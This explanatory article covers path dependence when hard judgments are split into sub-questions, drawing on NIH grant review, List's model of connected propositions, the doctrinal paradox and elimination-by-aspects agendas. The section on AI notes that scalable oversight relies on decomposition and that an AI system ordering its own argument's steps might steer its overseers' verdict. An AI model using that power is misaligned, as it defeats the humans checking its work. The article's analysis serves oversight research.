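# Path dependence when hard judgments are broken into sequences of simpler questions

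## What it means for an answer to depend on the path

In the study of judgment and decision-making, path dependence means that an answer depends on the route taken to reach it. A person, committee or computer program can answer a hard question directly, or answer a series of narrower questions and combine the results. These two approaches can produce different answers from the same facts, and so can asking the same narrow questions in a different order. Economists and psychologists have studied such effects since at least the 1970s, mostly in voting and in choices between gambles, and legal scholars later found similar effects in the reasoning of courts. More recently, the issue has come up in AI research, where some methods for checking the work of AI systems depend on breaking hard judgments into easy ones.

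### A grant application judged two ways

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research through grants, and panels of scientists score the applications. A reviewer could read an entire application and then say how good it is. This would be a whole judgment, which answers the full question in a single step, with all the material available.

Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most research project applications due since January 2025, reviewers assess how important the research is, how rigorous and feasible the methods are, and whether the team has the expertise and resources for the work. Each of these is a sub-question, a narrower question (often yes/no) whose answer helps settle the full one. A decomposition replaces the full question with sub-questions and a combination rule, which turns the sub-answers into a final answer.

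In a simplified version, a reviewer answers three yes/no questions, on importance, rigor and expertise, and NIH funds a project only if every answer is yes. Suppose an application proposes a bold experiment that would settle a long dispute, but the method has a gap. A reviewer who judges the application as a whole may decide to fund it because settling the dispute justifies the risk. Going question by question, the same reviewer answers yes on importance and expertise but no on rigor, so the application fails. The difference between the two results is a decomposition effect, because the reviewer's opinion of each part is the same in both cases.

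In the real procedure, reviewers answer the sub-questions and then give an overall score for the project's likely impact, so the sub-answers guide the final judgment but don't fully replace it.

### Parts, order and cuts

Researchers measure a decomposition effect by comparing a whole judgment with an answer built from parts. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) had some participants give each conference talk a single overall rating and others rate it on five criteria. An experiment like this can show the effect of splitting a judgment, but not whether the order of the five criteria made any difference.

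Path dependence occurs when two sequences of sub-questions produce different answers even though the facts and the judge's starting views are the same. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, define a starting view as the verdict a judge would give on a proposition if she considered it in isolation. These views must stay fixed because a judge who learns something halfway through has an ordinary reason to answer differently. If the two sequences contain the same sub-questions in a different order, the difference in answers is an order effect. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, showed that the outcome can vary with the order even when the starting views stay fixed.

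A partition effect is a change in the answer that comes from dividing the question, or the options, into different pieces. NIH's reform changed the division in this way. Before 2025, reviewers scored five criteria separately: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. The new framework groups the same five into three factors, one of which contains only approach. If a reviewer gave every heading equal weight, approach (the research methods) would have counted for a fifth of the total before the reform and a third after it, though nobody had decided that methods should matter more.

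Wording can confound all of these comparisons, because an experimenter who changes the wording and order of questions together cannot tell which one changed the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One was certain to save 200 people, and the other was a gamble. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain one, but when they were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Gold and List suggest that this effect is really path dependence, in which people who read "saved" think first of reasons about saving lives and stop once they reach an answer. They leave open how often real people reason this way.

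When the full question is which of several options to take, the sequence is often an agenda, a fixed order in which a group compares and eliminates options or sets of options. A panel awarding one grant might compare A with B and then the winner with C. Economists have mostly used "path dependence" to mean that the winner changes with the order of the comparisons. The opposite property, path independence, goes back to the economist Charles Plott. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) uses a weaker form of path independence, issue splitting, under which dividing the options into two subsets is enough to determine the outcome.

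### Who sees earlier answers, and whom they bind

Suppose three people each answer one question about the grant application without seeing the others' answers, and funding requires three yeses. The result is the same whatever order they answer in, although it may still differ from the result of judging the application as a whole. Order can matter only if something carries over from one answer to the next.

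One way an earlier answer can influence a later one is that the evaluator sees it. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* examines whether organizers in hiring and university admissions should give each evaluator complete applications or one attribute to rate across many applicants. Evaluators who rate a single attribute need not learn how the applicant did on the others. When one person answers every question, they can remember their earlier answers and be influenced by them, even if the organizer doesn't want that. According to the NIH (2025) training slides, NIH reviewers first submit scores and critiques individually, then read one another's critiques and adjust their scores if they see reason to. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the assigned reviewers announce their preliminary scores at the panel meeting before anyone has argued for them.

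Path dependence can also arise from obligation, when earlier answers are treated as binding and so limit what a judge may answer later. List gives the example of a government that first commits itself to low taxes. If it honors the commitment, it must reject later spending proposals, including some it would have accepted had they come up first. List calls this priority to the past. The government could equally give priority to the present by accepting a new proposal and revising the old commitment. Binding seems most sensible to List where the law requires respect for precedent, where reversing a decision would be expensive or damage credibility, or where the earlier question is logically prior to the later one. An agenda is also binding, since an option that loses early is not considered again.

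NIH treats importance as logically prior to methods, because good methods cannot make a minor question more important. A project's importance score therefore limits the best overall score it can get, and the limit is the same even if the reviewer scores the methods first. So a binding answer does not by itself create an order effect. It creates one when it binds because of its place in the sequence. A softer constraint applies at the end of the meeting, when the assigned reviewers' final scores set a range and a panel member who wants to score outside it has to give a reason.

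### Combination rules

The same sub-answers can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. The earlier application, for example, got a yes on importance, a no on rigor and a yes on expertise.

| Combination rule | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All must be yes | One no is enough to sink the application | Reject |
| Any yes is enough | One yes is enough to carry it | Fund |
| Majority | Two yeses out of three carry it | Fund |
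| Weighted sum | A yes earns 3 points for importance and 1 for each other question; the pass mark is 4 | Fund |

Graded scores can be combined in more ways. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, a project might get 5 for importance and 1 for rigor, which average to 3. The NIH (2025) guide for reviewers forbids averaging, and under its limit the project can score 5 at best. The rest of the combination rule is left to reviewers, who decide how much further a weakness in the methods should worsen the score and may weight the factors differently as long as they explain it.

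Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, identified this step, the conversion of unlike criteria into one measure of merit, as a place where bias can enter. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, argued that some bias is often unavoidable. If scores on different criteria share no common scale, nobody can say whether a project's significance exceeds its innovation. No rule can then at once handle every possible set of scores, favor a project that wins on all criteria, prevent any one criterion from overruling the rest, and rank two projects by their own scores alone. This argument does not apply if the scales are comparable, and NIH's limit seems to depend on their being comparable, since it treats a 5 for importance as equivalent to a 5 for overall impact.

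When several judges vote on several questions, majority rule can produce inconsistent answers. In the standard example of a three-judge court, a majority accepts each part of a claim, but a majority rejects the claim as a whole.

### When a different answer is a wrong one

The bold experiment got a yes when judged as a whole and a no when judged through the questions, but that alone doesn't show which answer was wrong. Excitement may have hidden a fatal gap from the reviewer in the whole judgment, or the questions may have left out something the reviewer rightly cared about, such as the value of a long shot. Sadler (2008), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that university marking has the second problem, because schemes of preset criteria fail to capture the full complexity of a judgment. Calling either answer an error requires a standard,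 and researchers use three.

The plainest standard for comparing routes to an answer is an external fact. If the question is whether a patient has a disease or a proof contains a gap, the better route is the one that gets it right more often. Psychologists call this standard correspondence. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, reports that Kenneth Hammond wanted researchers to accept it and its counterpart, coherence, as equals. For grants, the facts arrive late or never, so researchers often use agreement between raters instead. Arkes and colleagues found higher agreement with split ratings in four of six conference sessions, significantly so in three. For posters, the advantage was not significant. Agreement is useful to a funder, but it doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because raters may share a blind spot.

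Coherence is consistency among a judge's own views, so it can be checked without outside facts. If a judge accepts some premises and accepts that they imply a conclusion, but rejects the conclusion, at least one of those judgments is wrong. Checking for coherence doesn't show which one, and a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong about everything.

The remaining standard is the judge's considered opinion after seeing both routes. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments. One pair of screens offered the same two gambles twice, first as a chain of chance events and then as a single set of odds. Among the 237 students who attended both sessions, 26.1% initially made inconsistent choices on the two screens. The experimenters showed students their conflicting choices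 together, asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and offered a chance to revise. Students revised conflicting choices 46.0% of the time, but revised choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time when given the same offer, so they were not just changing any choice they were asked about. Over the whole experiment, which tested six rules of consistency, conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%. Conflicts showed no sign of falling on one rule, which says that background events that might have happened but did not are irrelevant.

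Later evidence is more mixed. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people endorse abstract rules of choice, then make choices, then reconcile any conflicts between the two. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed those data rule by rule and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: preferences should not run in a circle, and removing an option a person would not have chosen should not change their choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule. The reanalysis found no such effect for rules about gambles in several stages, the closest case here to a split judgment.

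Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to spot violations of the more complicated rules. That would fit the Cornell result, because Benjamin and colleagues broke their rules into very simple pieces and gave students repeated chances to reconsider. If they are right, a person's considered opinion depends partly on how clearly someone lays out the conflict. The evidence is also thin, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of such experiments since 2010.

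### Why the question is practical for AI

Scalable oversight is the family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. Decomposition is an obvious candidate, because a person who cannot assess a long piece of research may still be able to check one step of it. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, treats as an open hypothesis the idea that people who do not know the big picture can solve hard problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions. In one of its examples, an OpenAI project, a language model summarized a book in pieces and then summarized the summaries. Most of the results were good, but the method may miss the high-level plot. Factored evaluation applies the same idea to checking, by giving each step of an argument to a separate judge who sees only that step. The supervisor has no reliable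 judgment of the whole to compare with the split one, and so could miss a decomposition effect. Path dependence also creates a strategic risk because, as List points out, whoever sets the order can influence the outcome without changing anyone's views. An AI system that lays out its own argument in steps may have some of that power.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal results show when the order of questions must affect the answer and when it cannot, given stated assumptions about the judge and the rule, but they do not show how often real judges meet those assumptions. Gold and List distinguish two conditions for order to matter in practice. The judge's starting views must conflict in a way that makes two paths lead to different answers, and real presentations of the problem must lead the judge down both paths.

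Experiments on people can show that the route caused a difference in answers if the experimenter assigns routes at random. However, many designs, including the disease experiment, give each route to a different group, so they don't show any individual giving contradictory answers. Giving both routes to the same person can show this, but the person remembers the first answer when giving the second.

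Records from surveys, courts and committees cover decisions with real stakes, often in large numbers. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, studied 123,707 NIH applications from 2010 to 2013. The score for approach was the strongest predictor of the overall score, and significance was a noticeably weaker one. (NIH now tells reviewers that importance should count most.) But the study had only averages of the reviewers' criterion scores, which hide how any one reviewer combined them, and no record contains the score the same panel would have given without the criteria.

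Researchers can put a question to the same language model by both routes thousands of times, with no memory carried from one run to the next, which they can't do with a person. The results hold for the models and prompts in the experiment, but may not carry over to other models, let alone to human judges. Trials of split-up oversight come closest to the practical question, particularly when the organizers know the right answer and the judges do not. The organizers can then score the judges' answers against the right one, but only on tasks that somebody can already check.

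## Yes/no decisions on connected propositions: when order must matter

List's 2004 model of path dependence, published in the *American Political Science Review*, describes a person or group deciding whether to accept each of several connected propositions. Propositions are connected when some answers rule out others. For example, anyone who accepts that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it cannot consistently deny that the defendant broke a valid contract.

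### One proposition at a time

The judge has a starting view on every proposition, and a decision path fixes the order in which she considers them. At each step she checks the new proposition against those she has already accepted. If they imply it, she accepts it, and if they imply its negation, she accepts the negation, whatever her starting view was. If they imply neither, she follows her starting view. This is an exact version of List's priority-to-the-past rule.

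In symbols, X is the set of propositions, and for every proposition φ it also contains the negation, ¬φ. The function δ records starting views: δ(φ) = 1 if the judge would accept φ in isolation, and δ(φ) = 0 if she would not. A judge with no opinion on φ has δ(φ) = 0 and δ(¬φ) = 0. Φₜ is the set of propositions she has accepted after step t, and Φ₀ is empty. When φₜ comes up at step t:

- if Φₜ₋₁ entails φₜ, she adds φₜ;
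- if Φₜ₋₁ entails ¬φₜ, she adds ¬φₜ;
- if it entails neither, she adds φₜ when δ(φₜ) = 1 and nothing when δ(φₜ) = 0.

List writes M(δ, Ω) for the set of propositions she accepts by the end of a path Ω. This set is always consistent, because the rule excludes any proposition that contradicts those accepted earlier. But if her starting views conflict, she has to give up at least one of them, and the order in which she considers the propositions determines which she gives up.

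In List's example for an individual, a man is inclined to accept five propositions about compulsory national service: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school; if they should be free, national service is not justifiable; national service reduces youth crime; if it reduces crime, it is justifiable; and national service is justifiable.

Suppose he starts with freedom. He accepts that young people should be free, and that this would make national service unjustifiable. When asked whether national service is justifiable, he is inclined to say yes, but his earlier answers commit him to saying no. He then accepts that national service reduces crime. He has to reject the last proposition, that reducing crime would justify national service, because he has already accepted that it reduces crime and denied that it is justifiable.

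If he starts with crime, he accepts that national service reduces it and that this would justify national service, so he concludes that national service is justifiable. He also accepts that national service would be unjustifiable if young people should be free to plan their own lives. When he considers that freedom last, he has to deny that they should have it. He reasons validly from the same starting views in both orders but reaches opposite conclusions.

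Swapping the last two steps of the first order has a stranger result. He accepts that reducing crime would justify national service, and then has to deny that national service reduces crime, so he settles a factual question about crime by his views on freedom. Gold and List acknowledge that one might expect nobody to reason this way, but they leave that question to experiments.

### A government that contradicts itself

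A group can have conflicting starting views even if each member's views are consistent. In List's second example, a version of one by the philosopher Philip Pettit, a three-member government votes separately on whether to raise spending on education, on health care and on defence, and on whether to raise taxes. Everyone agrees that the government can afford two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

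| | Education | Health care | Defence | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member wants two spending increases and no tax rise, which is affordable. But a majority supports each of the three increases, and the three together are unaffordable without a tax rise.

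Suppose the government votes on taxes in January, then on education, health care and defence in the following months. It rejects the tax rise unanimously and approves more money for education and health care. In April two of the three members want more for defence, but the earlier decisions rule it out. If taxes come last, the government approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, although every member opposes the rise. In this example, the government always has to go against the majority of its members on the last proposal, so it can end up with four different budgets depending on which proposal comes last.

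### Why conflicting views are the cause

List's first theorem is that two orders can lead to contradictory answers if and only if the judge's starting views cannot all be true. Formally, for any φ in X, there are paths Ω₁ and Ω₂ with φ in M(δ, Ω₁) and ¬φ in M(δ, Ω₂) if and only if X has two individually consistent subsets, Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, such that the judge is inclined to accept every member of both, Ψ₁ entails φ, and Ψ₂ entails ¬φ.

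Such a conflict is enough to make the outcome depend on the order. If the propositions in Ψ₁ come first, the judge accepts them all because they are consistent with one another. If φ comes next, she has to accept it. If the propositions in Ψ₂ come first instead, she has to accept ¬φ by the same reasoning.

The other half of the proof shows that nothing else can produce contradictory answers. The judge accepts a proposition only if she was already inclined to accept it or if propositions she had already accepted implied it. Everything she accepts therefore follows from her starting views. If one path leads to φ and another to ¬φ, some of her starting views imply φ and others imply ¬φ, so they cannot all be true.

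The theorem guarantees that at least two orders will give different results, but many pairs of orders may give the same result. In the national service example, swapping the first two steps of the first order makes no difference.

A weaker kind of path dependence, in which outcomes differ without contradicting each other, can occur even when the starting views are consistent. Suppose a grant reviewer is inclined to accept that a trial needs 200 patients and that, if it does, the hospital cannot recruit enough, but she has never formed an opinion on whether it can. She leaves that question unanswered if it comes first, but if it comes last, her other answers imply that the hospital can't. Her starting views violate deductive closure, the requirement to accept whatever follows from the things one accepts. List proves that, for consistent starting views, a proposition φ appears in some outcomes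 and not in others if and only if the judge accepts propositions that entail φ but has δ(φ) = 0.

If a judge takes a side on every proposition and never accepts both a proposition and its negation, any gap in deductive closure is enough to allow contradictory outcomes. An individual could in principle avoid both kinds of path dependence by thinking more carefully. Gold and List point out that this is demanding, since she would have to work out what every combination of her views implies.

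### The three-judge court

A group's decisions can depend on the order of the questions even when every member is careful. The best-known example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986, although List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes a similar one from 1921. Three judges hear a contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and he broke it.

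| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each premise and apply the law to the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. It is a decomposition effect in a group, because each judge's overall judgment agrees with his or her own answers to the sub-questions, but the court's majority judgment does not agree with its majority answers.

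Premise-by-premise voting can produce a verdict that the judges reject by more than one vote. *Sequential aggregation of judgments* (Peleg and Zamir, 2017) gives an example with five judges. One accepts both premises, two accept only that the contract was valid, and two accept only that the defendant broke it. Each premise passes by three votes to two, so premise-by-premise voting makes the defendant liable although four of the five judges think he is not.

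Peleg and Zamir also have the original court decide in sequence, with earlier majority decisions binding later ones. The defendant is liable if the verdict comes after both premises and not liable if it comes before either of them. If he is not liable, the court must then answer no to the last premise. In the order validity, verdict, breach, it finds that the contract was valid but the defendant did not break it. In the order breach, verdict, validity, it finds that he broke the contract but that it was not valid. Two of the three judges disagree with each of these combined findings.

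One judge supported the liable verdict, whereas nobody in List's government wanted the tax rise. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, trace this difference to how many propositions conflict with one another. They look at sets of propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. If no such set has more than two propositions, the order of majority votes never matters. If the largest has three, as in the court, order can matter, but the outcome cannot overrule a unanimous view. This is because any two majorities share at least one person, who accepts both premises and so must accept what follows from them. With sets of four or more, the outcome may follow from three majorities that have no person in common, as the tax rise did.

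Always voting on taxes first does not reliably prevent this. Suppose all three members of a government want more money for defence. One opposes more for education, another opposes more for health care, and both oppose a tax rise. The third wants every increase and accepts the tax rise. If they vote on taxes first and defence last, they reject the tax rise, approve the education and health care increases, and must then refuse the defence money that all of them want. Nehring and colleagues prove that a well-chosen order can always protect unanimous views when a group ranks options, but that no order can do so for connected propositions in general.

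### No voting rule protects every group

Rules other than majority rule also have this problem. A systematic rule decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, and in the same way for all propositions. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no systematic rule can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones. List used their result to show that every systematic rule that is also anonymous, meaning that it counts all members equally, is path dependent for some groups.

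To see why, suppose a group had a rule under which order never mattered. Each proposition would then get the same answer as if the group had considered it first, with no earlier decisions to bind the group. That answer is the result of the vote on the proposition. So the separate votes would have to be consistent with one another and settle every question, whatever views the members held.

The court example shows that they cannot. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that he is not liable. An anonymous rule can consider only how many judges accept each proposition. That number is always two, so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule accepts none and still has to answer every question, it must find that the contract was invalid, that the defendant did not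 break it, and that he is liable, which is also contradictory. In groups with an even number of members, a tied vote on liability causes the same problem.

An aggregation function maps the n members' answers on one proposition, each 0 or 1, to a single 0 or 1 for the group. By List's theorem, no anonymous aggregation function guarantees that M(δ, Ω) is both complete and the same for every Ω across all possible combinations of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual views. Many actual combinations cause no such problem.

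### Choosing the order, and lying along the way

In List's government, a minister who sets the order of votes could put the tax vote last to get more defence spending, or put taxes first and defence last to prevent it. List notes that whoever sets the order must know enough about the members' views and be able to work out which order produces the desired result.

Fixing the order removes that power, but voters can still gain by voting against their real views. Suppose the tax vote always comes first and defence last, and member 3 cares most about defence. She favors more money for health care, but if she votes against it, the increase fails, which leaves room for defence spending, and that passes. Judge 3 has a similar opportunity in Peleg and Zamir's court example. They regard voting on the premises first as the natural order, but it allows judge 3, who thinks the contract is invalid, to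 prevent a liable verdict by falsely voting that the defendant did not break it.

List proves that no single member can gain by lying when every order would give the same result. The proof assumes that extra votes for a proposition never count against it, and that members never prefer an outcome further from their own views. So even a group with a fixed order has a reason to care whether another order would have changed the outcome. However, path dependence does not always create an opportunity to lie, because sometimes no single member's vote is decisive.

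### What a group can give up

List considers three ways around the theorem, each dropping one of its conditions. The first is to leave some questions unanswered. If a group accepts only what its members accept unanimously, order stops mattering, but every member has a veto and the group may decide very little. A supermajority rule is less strict. With m distinct yes/no questions, accepting only propositions that get more than (m − 1)/m of the votes prevents contradictory outcomes. With ten questions, the threshold is above 90%, so fewer than a tenth of the members dissent from each accepted proposition. At least one member therefore accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. But a tenth of the members can block any decision, and the weaker kind of path dependence can remain.

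Another option is to stop counting members equally and let one member with consistent judgments decide everything. This removes path dependence but defeats the purpose of deciding as a group.

List finds more promise in groups whose members can be lined up, perhaps from most liberal to most conservative, so that on every proposition those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so majority decisions are as consistent as that person's views. List's government cannot be lined up this way, because each member is alone on one of the spending questions, and a member who is alone must be at one of the line's two ends. Whether real groups meet the condition is an empirical question, and enforcing it would mean forbidding some opinions.

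Peleg and Zamir discuss a rule that avoids sequences by choosing the complete set of answers that the most judges share. Under this rule, the defendant in their five-judge case is not liable. In the original court, every judge has a different set of answers, so the rule produces a three-way tie. For bodies such as cabinets and parliaments, where issues arrive over time, Peleg and Zamir prefer to accept dependence on order. Against this kind of proposal, List argues that an order that changes the outcome needs a justification, even if everyone agrees to it.

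### Framing as a choice of path

Gold and List apply the model to a person choosing between two options. The target proposition is that she prefers one to the other, and the background propositions are facts and principles that bear on the choice. She goes through the background propositions until they settle the target.

On one account of the disease experiment described earlier, a person is inclined to accept two principles. The first is that it is not worth risking that nobody is saved, which favors the certain program. The second is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death, which favors the gamble. She may not notice that these conflict. On this account, the wording changes only which principle she considers first, not her values or her beliefs about the programs.

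Gold and List explain a second puzzle in the same way. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, each worth $1.40 on average. One gave an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. In a follow-up casino study with similar gambles, 81% of the participants who chose the gamble with the likelier win still set a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Gold and List suggest that choosing leads people to think first about the chance of winning, while pricing leads them to think first about the prize.

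Gold and List cite some direct evidence for this second case, a 1989 study by Schkade and Johnson that recorded what people looked at. It found that those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Gold and List offer no such record for the disease experiment. The model's fit to the choices is also a weak test, because they picked the background propositions knowing what people had chosen. A stronger test would measure people's starting views separately and then predict which people the wording could sway. Under the rival explanation, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses. Gold and List consider it an advantage of their model that it also covers choices without risk, such as judging beef labeled "75% lean" or "25% fat".

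### Doubt, revision and oversight of one's own logic

The judge in List's model either accepts a proposition or does not, with no degrees of belief. List thinks this suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of each of two unrelated premises. She should be only 49% sure of the conclusion that both are true, so she can reasonably accept each premise and reject the conclusion. In the yes/no model, these starting views are inconsistent, and her verdict depends on the order in which she considers the propositions. If she carried her 70% forward at each step instead of a plain yes, she would arrive at 49% whichever premise came first. List mentions degrees of belief as a possible extension but does not develop the idea.

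The difficulty remains when members hold degrees of belief but the group must answer yes or no. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) examines rules that turn members' probabilities into collective yes/no beliefs. When the propositions are richly enough connected, the only rules that meet the paper's conditions are oligarchies, which leave the decision to a fixed subset of members.

The ban on revising earlier answers matters too. Under the opposite rule, priority to the present, the government that votes on taxes last would keep taxes where they are and cancel a spending increase it had already approved. The rule doesn't determine which increase to cancel, so the government needs another principle to choose. Order still matters, because later decisions now override earlier ones. A judge could avoid this effect of order by reopening every answer at the end and asking which set is best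 overall, but she would then be making something close to a whole judgment.

List's judge notices everything that her earlier answers imply. A judge who noticed none of these implications would follow her starting views at every step and finish with the same contradictory answers in any order. Real judges presumably fall somewhere in between. Checking what earlier answers imply can also take substantial computation when there are many propositions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) uses Peleg and Zamir's procedure, which has a fixed order and binding majority decisions, and shows that a computer can do this checking efficiently for the family of propositions it studies.

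## Choosing by elimination: which sequences change the choice

List's judge accepts or rejects propositions, but someone who has to pick one of several options often works by elimination, narrowing the field in stages. A university department hiring a junior professor might choose a subfield and then look for the best candidate within it. For a senior post, where it knows the candidates better, it might find the best person in each subfield and then compare those few. Hauser (1986), in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, calls an agenda top-down if it starts with a choice between groups. A bottom-up agenda works like a sports tournament, in which the winners of small comparisons then face each other.

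Either agenda may lead the department to hire someone other than the person it would have chosen if it had considered all the candidates at once. Whether this happens depends on the rule the department uses at each stage and on how the agenda groups the candidates.

### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a widely used rule that treats each option as a set of aspects, which are features an option either has or lacks. Each aspect has a weight, which measures how much it matters to the chooser. She picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option without it. She repeats this with the aspects of the remaining options until one option is left. She ignores any aspect that all the remaining options share, because it can't eliminate any of them.

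In symbols, if A is the set of options still in play, the chance that she chooses x is

P(x | A) = Σ w(α) · P(x | A(α)) ÷ Σ w(β)

The upper sum runs over the aspects α of x, and the lower sum runs over all the aspects β found in A except those shared by every option. A(α) is the set of options in A that have aspect α.

One of Hauser's examples is a market with four televisions: a color console (a set built as a piece of furniture), a color portable, a black-and-white console and a black-and-white portable. In Hauser's main calculation, a buyer gives "console" a weight of .251, "portable" .249, "color" .499 and "black and white" .001. She strongly prefers color but barely cares whether the set is a console or a portable.

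She can choose the black-and-white portable in two ways. She may draw "portable" (.249) and then, between the two portables, draw "black and white" rather than "color" (.001 out of .500, or .002). Or she may draw "black and white" (.001) and then "portable" rather than "console" (.249 out of .500, or .498). The total probability is .249 × .002 + .001 × .498, or about 0.001.

Tversky's rule was a response to a simpler one, the constant-ratio rule, which gives each option a single value and makes its chance of being chosen proportional to that value. The ratio between two options' chances is then the same whatever other options are available. This is a problem when options resemble one another. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk, and a dealer adds a second Accord that is almost identical to the first. Under the constant-ratio rule, each car now has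 a one-third chance, so the Accords' combined share rises from 50% to 67%. Under elimination by aspects, a buyer who draws a feature of the Accords keeps both and then has to choose between them, so the Buick stays at about 50% and each Accord gets about 25%.

### Preference trees

With ten options, elimination by aspects can require up to 1,022 weights, one for each aspect that some but not all of the options could have. In 1979 Tversky and the psychologist Shmuel Sattath proposed a restricted version, the preference tree, which needs at most 18 weights for ten options. In a preference tree, options form groups within groups, and separate branches have no aspects in common. Cars might divide into Japanese and American, and Japanese cars into Hondas and Toyotas. A Honda built in the United States would not fit this tree if buyers thought of it as American, because it would share aspects with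 cars on both branches.

An agenda fits a tree if its groups never cut across the tree's groups. More exactly, some tree with the same options must contain every group in the agenda and every group in the original tree.

The three cars make a small tree, with the two Accords on one branch and the Buick on the other. An agenda that first compares the Accords as a group with the Buick matches this tree. Tversky and Sattath assume that the probability of choosing a group equals the sum of its members' probabilities in a direct choice. The buyer therefore picks the Accords as a group half the time and then chooses each one equally often, as before.

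If a salesman pairs one Accord with the Buick and has her choose between that pair and the other Accord, she picks the pair 75% of the time, because the Accord and the Buick in it have direct chances of 25% and 50%. She is then equally likely to take either car in the pair. This partition effect lowers the Buick's chance from 50% to 37.5% and raises the paired Accord's from 25% to 37.5%, although her weights have not changed.

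### Hauser's theorems on top-down agendas

Hauser proved that the constant-ratio rule is the only probabilistic rule that no top-down agenda can affect. A rule is unaffected only if, for every group A that contains x, the chance of choosing x from the full set T equals the chance of choosing A from T multiplied by the chance of choosing x from A. This requirement, Luce's choice axiom, defines the constant-ratio rule. For example, if the options are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best one has a direct chance of 4/10. If an agenda groups it with the option worth 1, a chooser picks the group 5/10 of the time and then the best option 4/5 of the time, which also gives 4/10.

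Under elimination by aspects, an agenda doesn't change any option's chances of being chosen if the options form a preference tree and the agenda fits it, or if the options form a factorial structure, in which every combination of features appears, and the agenda divides them by feature. The four televisions form a factorial structure, so a buyer can decide first between consoles and portables, or first between color and black and white, without changing any television's chances. Any other agenda changes the chances, except for particular sets of weights at which the effects cancel.

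An agenda that groups the color console with the black-and-white portable ignores the features. With the weights given above, the chances are:

| Television | Direct choice | Console or portable first | Strongest grouped with weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color console | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.376 |
| Color portable | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.373 |
| Black-and-white console | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Black-and-white portable | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

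The weakest television's chance of being chosen rises about 125-fold when the buyer picks a pair first and this set is paired with the color console. In a direct choice, it has to win two draws, one on color and one on the cabinet, and it almost never wins the one on color. Against the color console alone, it has to win only one draw, because the two share no features. "Portable" and "black and white" together have a quarter of the total weight, so it wins a quarter of the time. The buyer picks this pair about half the time, mostly because the color console is in it.

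Hauser shows that, with four options built from two pairs of features, grouping the strongest option with the weakest helps the weakest and hurts the strongest, whatever the weights. A company with an inferior copier therefore gains if buyers compare it only with the market leader's. But comparing an option with a stronger rival other than the leader can hurt it. Suppose the weights are .03 for console, .01 for portable, .81 for color and .15 for black and white. Grouping the strongest with the weakest raises the black-and-white portable's chance of being chosen from 0.04 to 0.11. It also pairs the black-and-white console with a stronger rival, the color portable, which lowers the console's chance from 0.12 to 0.06.

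These calculations assume that the buyer knows what each group contains. Hauser also considers buyers who know less and judge a group by its features. In his example, one tour company offers two trips to Japan, one on Japan Air Lines with free drinks and one on Northwest. Another offers Japan on Japan Air Lines without free drinks, or Hong Kong on Northwest. Anyone choosing by elimination directly among the four trips would never take the Japan Air Lines trip without drinks, because the same trip is available with them.

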